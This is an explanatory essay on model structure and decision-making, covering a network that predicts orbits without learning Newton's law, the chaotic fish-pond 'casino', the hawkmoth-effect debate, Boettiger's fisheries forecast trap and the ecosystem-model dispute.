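Nobody has exact equations for the weather to compare a network with. For planets, Newton's law of gravity is very close to exact, as eclipse forecasts show. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a network that predicted the paths of planets almost perfectly, then asked whether it had learned Newton's law.

Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities when given a new problem about the same planets. Vafa and colleagues tested this by training the network a little further to predict the force on a planet. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each slice of the data. They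 concluded that the network had learned a patchwork of rules of thumb.

A simple case shows how that can happen. Suppose a planet moves around the Sun in a circle at constant speed, turning through an angle θ between observations. If p is its position relative to the Sun, then

p(next) = 2 cos θ × p(now) − p(previous)

This rule is exact. A forecaster can work out θ from three past positions and then predict the orbit forever, without knowing any masses or forces. But as a law of motion, the rule implies that the Sun's pull grows in proportion to distance, whereas gravity weakens with distance. Observations of the orbit cannot reveal this mistake, because the planet's distance from the Sun never changes. Each planet also needs its own θ, so a set of these rules would predict every circular orbit perfectly but imply a different law for each planet.

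The rules would fail if something changed. If the Sun suddenly lost half its mass, Newton's law would give the new paths at once, while someone with only the rules would have to wait for new observations and might find the orbits were no longer circles. Kepler's ellipses had much the same limitation before Newton, since they described the planets' paths very accurately but did not explain them.

As with the two aquifers, accurate forecasts did not prove that the model had the right structure, even though here that structure is a single short equation. The experiment doesn't show that a network could never learn that equation. It tests what the network uses when it is trained further on a new task, and the network might contain information about forces that this training doesn't reveal. Different training data, such as data in which the masses change over time, might also give a different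 result.

It is also unclear how far the result applies to weather. Sun and colleagues found that even FourCastNet networks trained on all the data broke a basic balance of forces within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre. In this balance, the pressure gradient matches the combined effects of the Earth's rotation and the curving wind. But Chalumeau and colleagues found that newer networks reproduce the way wind and pressure vary together in cyclones, once the comparison is adjusted for the networks making storms too weak. FGN did so even though its training scored each variable and each place separately, so the score did not directly require wind and pressure to match.

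## Whether approximate models can guide decisions

A network that predicts orbits using the wrong law of gravity is good enough for someone who only wants to know where Mars will be next month. But people also rely on models to set insurance premiums and fishing quotas and to design flood defences. Some philosophers and ecologists argue that a model can be nearly right, or have an excellent score, and still lead to terrible decisions.

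### The pond casino

In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every law of nature and the exact state of the world, and so could calculate the whole future. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, give this demon two apprentices, who forecast the number of fish in a pond from week to week. The senior apprentice knows the true equation but can't measure the starting population exactly. The freshman has the same measurements but the wrong equation. He uses the logistic map, with a growth rate of 4:

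x(next) = 4x(1 − x)

Here x is the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The true equation is

x(next) = (1 − ε) 4x(1 − x) + ε (16/5) x(1 − 2x² + x³)

with ε = 0.1. Du and Smith used the same pair of equations in their work on parameters. The true one looks complicated, but it simplifies. If the logistic map forecasts y for next week, the true value is y − 0.02y(1 − y). So the freshman's forecast for the coming week is never too low, and it is too high by at most 0.005.

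The table shows what happens when both equations start from exactly 0.3.

| Week | Freshman's equation | True equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.540 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.346 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

By week 10 the freshman forecasts an almost empty pond, when it is really about a third full.

A sensible forecaster of a chaotic system would give probabilities instead of a single path. Frigg and colleagues therefore gave both apprentices the same 1,024 plausible starting populations, ran each one forward, and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal ranges. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. When the researchers repeated this from 2,048 different starting points, the freshman's eight-week probabilities agreed with the senior's only about a quarter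 of the time. In almost half the cases, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them was 7 or more, out of a possible maximum of about 10.4 in this experiment.

Errors in this system double each week on average, so an error of a few thousandths takes about seven weeks to become as large as the population's normal fluctuations. A measurement error of the same size would distort the forecast just as much. But the apprentices' 1,024 starting values account only for measurement error, so the freshman's probabilities ignore the error in his equation and are confident but wrong.

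The freshman then opens a casino. Customers bet on which of the 32 ranges the population will be in after four weeks, when his probabilities still look good. He pays the reciprocal of his probability, so a £1 bet on a range with a probability of 1/8 returns £8 if it wins. Nine customers who know nothing about fish arrive with £1,000 each. One always bets a tenth of his money on ranges that the freshman gives a probability above 1/2, another on ranges between 1/4 and 1/2, and so on down to ranges at 1/256 or less.

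With the true probabilities, these bets would be fair and nobody could expect to make money. But after 2,500 rounds, seven of the nine customers had at least ten times what they started with, and the other two were broke. Frigg and colleagues then gave the casino £1 million and ran it from 2,048 starting points. Most of the casinos went bust within a few rounds, and the last one closed after 40.

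Most of the losses come from events that are quite likely but that the freshman considers very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues suggest that he cap his payouts. If he never pays more than 20 times the stake, two customers still win. At 10 times, one does, and at 5 times nobody does. The reciprocals of such payouts add up to more than 1, so they are no longer probabilities. Frigg and colleagues argue that someone who knows a model is imperfect should not turn its output into probabilities at all. But the protection is expensive: at the 5-times limit, a customer who put £1 on every range would pay £32 and get back at most £5.

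The freshman also has an easier remedy, which is to correct his forecasts using his own records. Customers who follow such simple rules can profit only if some events happen more often than he expects, and his records would soon show which ones. Weather forecasters use records in this way to correct an ensemble whose forecasts are too close together. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a forecaster may be able to tell good forecasts from bad ones when a system keeps returning to similar states. The pond does keep returning to similar states, so the freshman's ruin depends partly on his never checking his past forecasts against what happened.

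### The hawkmoth effect and its critics

Erica Thompson introduced the term "hawkmoth effect" in 2013 for the way a small error in a model's structure can ruin its forecasts. It is a counterpart to the butterfly effect, which in this debate means sensitivity to the starting state. Thompson and Smith (2013) write that a good approximation "is not necessarily a good model" for prediction.

Frigg and colleagues are mainly worried about local climate projections. The UK Climate Projections published in 2009 (UKCP09) gave detailed probabilities up to the 2090s. Users could look up the temperature of the hottest day in central London in 2080, or generate daily weather on a 5-kilometre grid. Frigg and colleagues think the hawkmoth effect is a serious obstacle to using such figures rationally. They add that the effect casts no doubt on human-caused climate change, which basic physics and observations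 support.

Frigg and colleagues also make a general argument, because the fish pond example proves little about the climate. A system is structurally stable if every slightly altered version of its equations is topologically equivalent to it, meaning that a continuous relabelling of the system's states turns the paths of one version into the paths of the other. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some unstable systems have no stable systems close to them. Frigg and colleagues conclude that anyone who predicts with a nonlinear model should have to argue that it is structurally stable. They concede that nobody has proved that instability leads to bad probabilities, but they call the link plausible.

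Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, object to using this argument to cast doubt on climate models in general. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, deny that a lack of structural stability is a kind of chaos. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecaster can work out roughly how long a forecast will stay reliable. A lack of structural stability implies nothing about how large the errors will become or how fast they will grow.

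The fish equations support this objection better than either side might expect, because they are topologically equivalent. Both curves rise from 0 to exactly 1 and fall back to 0, and a continuous relabelling turns every path of one equation into a path of the other. The freshman's probabilities still fail, because ordinary chaos amplifies a small error that his equation makes every week.

Nabergall and his co-authors also consider the pond untypical, and think that the error after one step is a poor measure of how close a model is to the truth. Suppose a climate model moves forward in steps of ten minutes, and each step makes the air a thousandth of a degree too warm. After a year, the model would be more than 50°C too warm. Climate scientists would never call such a model nearly correct, so its failure would not show that nearly correct models are useless.

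Another objection is that climate scientists mostly forecast averages over decades, which may be much less sensitive to structural error than the state on a particular date. This is true of the pond, where the true population averages about 0.4975 in the long run and the freshman's equation gives 0.5. A fish farmer who wants to know the typical stock could safely use the freshman's equation. Frigg and colleagues also found that the two sets of probabilities became similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, when both approached their long-run pattern.

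But Frigg and colleagues warn that small model errors may matter more in other systems, and this can happen even in the logistic map. At a growth rate of 3.82 the population appears chaotic, but at 3.83 it settles into an exact three-step cycle of about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96. The two curves never differ by more than 0.0025, yet someone who used one equation in place of the other would get the long-run probabilities badly wrong. The climate poses a further difficulty because it is changing and so has no fixed long-run pattern.

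Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, reply that their critics' objections all fail. They restate their claim as a conditional, saying that if a model is structurally unstable, structural error limits how well it can ever forecast the probabilities decision-makers need. It is very hard to find out whether climate models meet that condition. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that Smale's theorem leaves room for whole classes of stable climate models. Lam still thinks stability matters, because an unstable model might settle into a different kind of long-run behaviour from the real climate. He also observes that both sides agree structural error can be a real worry in some cases and differ mainly over how many.

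Weather forecasting is evidence against the broad claim that a small structural error makes a nonlinear model's probabilities useless. Every weather model is misspecified and the atmosphere is chaotic, yet ensembles give useful probabilities for many days ahead. Forecasters know this because they can compare each day's forecast with what happened. Nobody can check a forecast of the hottest day in London in 2080 until it is too late to act on the result. The warning about structural error therefore applies much more to detailed probabilities about the distant future, where a good short-range record doesn't guarantee accuracy, than to forecasts that someone can check and correct every week.

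### The forecast trap

Checking forecasts is not always enough, however. In *The Forecast Trap*, Boettiger describes managers who compare their forecasts with the outcomes every year, find that they match, and still deplete a fishery.

Boettiger simulated striped bass and cormorants that both feed on three competing species of herring. A manager can count the bass and cormorants but not the herring, and has to choose a fixed amount of fishing for herring and for bass. Conserving cormorants counts for half of the manager's goal, and the two harvests count for a quarter each. The manager can choose between two models that are both consistent with the limited historical data and both treat the three herring species as one.

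Model A has the right food web, in which bass and cormorants both eat herring. Model B omits the link between bass and herring and oversimplifies the one between herring and cormorants. The table shows what happened when the manager adopted the best policy according to each model.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Accurate well into the future | Too high for bass and too low for cormorants, with outcomes far outside the forecast range |
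| Populations | Steady decline | No such decline |
| Share of the attainable benefit | 38% | Almost 100% |

Model A correctly forecast the decline that its own policy caused. A manager who used it would have concluded that the model was excellent and that the fishery could do no better. Model A was also closer to the true structure, so the result counts as much against choosing models for their realistic mechanisms as against choosing them for their forecast scores. Boettiger notes that its parameters for herring growth were less accurate than the rest because there were no herring counts. This may have led to the poor policy, since the amount of herring to catch depends on how fast they grow.

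### One feature of the growth curve

To find out how this can happen, Boettiger studied a single species, for which a computer can calculate the best policy under each model. Each year the manager counts the fish and sets a quota, aiming for the largest catch over the long run. If the manager leaves a stock of s after fishing and it grows to f(s) by the next year, the catch that keeps the stock steady is f(s) − s. When future catches count as much as present ones and there is not too much randomness, the best policy is to leave the stock at which f(s) − s is greatest. The policy therefore depends only on the stock size at which this growth curve peaks, not on the height of the peak or the rest of the curve.

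In this example, a fishery can hold 100,000 tonnes of fish, and s is the stock as a fraction of that. The true growth, in thousands of tonnes a year, is 135s²(1 − s). It is 30s(1 − 0.75s) in model 1 and 70s(1 − s) in model 2. These curves are simpler than Boettiger's but have the same important features. All figures in the table are in thousands of tonnes.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | True model |
|---|---|---|---|
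| Growth forecast for an unfished stock of 100 (actual: 0) | 7.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stock that the manager leaves each year | 67 | 50 | 67 |
| Catch that the manager expects | 10.0 | 17.5 | 20.0 |
| Catch that the manager gets | 20.0 | 16.9 | 20.0 |

Model 2 forecasts much better than Model 1, with or without fishing, but it leads the manager to overfish. Model 1 is wrong about almost everything except the position of the peak, so every year the catch is twice as large as its user expects. Yet in Boettiger's simulations, the stock and the profits were both substantially higher under Model 1. Choosing between two approximations by their forecast scores can therefore lead to worse decisions. The result doesn't count against knowing the true structure, because the true model would have done well at both forecasting and management.

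Model 2's user never discovers the problem, because the policy keeps the stock at 50, where the model is accurate, and a manager who trusts the model has no reason to experiment. If the manager did try leaving 67, model 2 would forecast growth of 15.6, but actual growth would be 20.

### When learning makes things worse

Boettiger also tested a manager who keeps both models and updates the weight on each as new data arrive. This manager began 99% sure of model 1, which has the right policy. After one update, nearly all the weight was on model 2, and both the stock and the harvest fell.

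The same thing happens with the simpler curves. Suppose growth varies randomly from year to year with a standard deviation of 3, and the manager sets each year's quota from the weighted average of the two models. Model 1's forecasts are off by about 10, so the odds of 99 to 1 in its favour drop to roughly even after one typical year. After two years, the odds are about 50 to 1 in favour of model 2, and the manager is leaving a stock close to 50.

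Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much better someone does with it than without it. In Boettiger's simulation, the value of learning was −58%, meaning that the manager earned 58% less than from using model 1 alone. The value was still −32% when the manager could choose from 42 models spread over a wide range of parameter values. On average, learning can't have a negative value for a Bayesian whose prior beliefs are right about how the system might work. But the true curve was outside the family of curves that contained all 42 candidates, and updating favoured the candidates with the best forecasts, regardless of how good their policies were.

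The percentages exaggerate the danger of learning, because the manager who ignores the data starts out almost certain of the model that happens to have the right policy. Someone who started with model 2 would have had nothing to lose by learning. Boettiger's examples prove that better forecasts can lead to worse decisions, but he accepts that they can't establish how often this happens. In an earlier draft, he gave two conditions that make this possible: the true model is not among the candidates, and some other model has the same best policy as the true one. Both are probably common. For the simple fishery, infinitely many models have the right policy, because any model with its peak in the right place does.

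### The dispute over ecosystem models

Boettiger's fisheries were simulations, but ecologists have since argued over a similar problem with living organisms. Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes-Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Ecosystem Models Cannot Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, used data from hundreds of microcosms, small communities of species that researchers keep under controlled conditions. The researchers had data on every species, with little noise. They fitted the Lotka-Volterra equations, a standard model of interacting species:

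dNᵢ/dt = Nᵢ (rᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼNⱼ)

Nᵢ is the number of individuals of species i, rᵢ is its own growth rate, and aᵢⱼ is the effect of species j on species i. A model of five species requires 30 parameters.

For each microcosm, the researchers found many sets of parameters that fitted about equally well, thousands in all. These sets differed on which species helped or harmed which, and they did not reliably predict what happened next or what happened after an intervention. The researchers could not have picked out the good sets by looking for plausible parameters, because two sets sometimes had similar parameters but gave very different predictions for an intervention, or the reverse.

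A model's good fit to past data can leave the effect of an intervention undetermined. Suppose species A and B have both had an abundance of 1 throughout the record, and a conservation agency is considering removing B to help a threatened species, C. Here are three possible rules for C's growth rate.

| C's growth rate | With A and B present | After removing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1A + 0.1B | 0.2 | 0.1 |
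| 0.3A − 0.1B | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| −0.1A + 0.3B | 0.2 | −0.1 |

All three rules fit the record perfectly and forecast C's future correctly as long as nobody interferes. But removing B would speed up C's growth under one rule, slow it under another, and drive C towards extinction under the third. More data of the same kind would not help the agency choose.

In *Ecosystem Models Can Predict the Consequences of Conservation Management Decisions*, Woodstock and Harris (2025) object to the study's title. They agree that such forecasts are difficult, but think that one experiment with Lotka-Volterra equations can't justify rejecting a whole class of models. In the simplest version of those equations, a predator that eats 10 fish a day when there are 100 in a lake eats 100 a day when there are 1,000. Real predators get full, need time to handle each catch, and can't reach prey that hide. The models that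 fisheries agencies use allow for such limits. Woodstock and Harris also point to methods that penalise overfitting, and to models that include only the few groups of species relevant to a particular decision. US agencies have used ecosystem models to set limits on fishing for small Atlantic fish that larger fish eat, and to account for the effects of toxic algae on a species of grouper.

In a clarification published in October 2025, Lubiana Botelho and colleagues deny having called all ecosystem models unreliable, and say that a single study can't establish how widespread the problem is. They had already tried a penalty for overfitting, formal model selection, a more nonlinear version of the equations and a different measure of fit, but none of these improved the predictions. They accept that the equations may have had the wrong structure, but doubt that adding the missing limits would solve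 the problem, because more complicated models have even more parameters that the data can't determine.

Woodstock and Harris are right that the original title claims too much. They also quote the study as having "broader implications for ecosystem models as a class", which is hard to reconcile with the later clarification. But much of their own evidence is that expert panels have approved certain models and that agencies use them. They also cite improved population forecasts, and Boettiger's model A had excellent population forecasts too. Better evidence would come from models that correctly predicted the effect of an intervention before anyone carried it out.

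### Decisions that change the system

A farmer can protect a crop from frost for £10, and loses £100 if frost strikes an unprotected crop. Protection is worthwhile when the chance of frost is above 10%. If the true chance is 70% and the forecast is 30%, the farmer protects the crop anyway and the error costs nothing. If the true chance is 15% and the forecast is 5%, the farmer leaves the crop unprotected and loses £15 on average instead of £10. Yet the log score penalises the first error almost five times as heavily as the second.

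So a good score can mislead the farmer too, but the farmer's actions don't affect whether frost comes, so the farmer can easily calculate from past records what following each forecaster's advice would have cost. The average cost is a proper score, and a farmer who ranks forecasters by it doesn't need to judge how they make their forecasts. The same applies to an airline that plans around the wind, or a shop that orders umbrellas, as long as the climate or the customers do not change too much.

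A fishery manager can't do this, because the quota changes the number of fish. The records contain growth rates only for the stock sizes that past quotas produced, and the manager needs to know what would happen at other sizes. The conservation agency has the same problem with species B, and so does the central bank in the Lucas critique, because its new policy changes what people expect. These decisions require a model whose structure correctly represents the effects of the action. A high score on past data is weak evidence of that unless the data include similar actions.

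A model can often be wrong about the parts of the structure that the decision doesn't depend on. The fishery manager needs to know where the growth curve peaks, and the agency needs to know how B affects C. Someone who can't work out the right structure by reasoning can sometimes find the important part by experiment. The agency could remove B from a few lakes and compare them with lakes that still have it. Boettiger suggests that managers occasionally try quotas that none of their models recommends, but warns that this is not always a good idea, since an experiment can harm the stock.

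Managers can also look for policies that do acceptably well under many models, even if they are not the best under any. Boettiger gives the example of raising the harvest slightly if the stock has grown and lowering it slightly if it has shrunk. This rule needs no forecast, and although it falls short of the best policy, it works reasonably well for a wide range of growth curves with a single peak. For flood defences or a nuclear waste store, where nobody can experiment or wait to see how accurate forecasts prove, a robust policy may be more useful than a precise probability.
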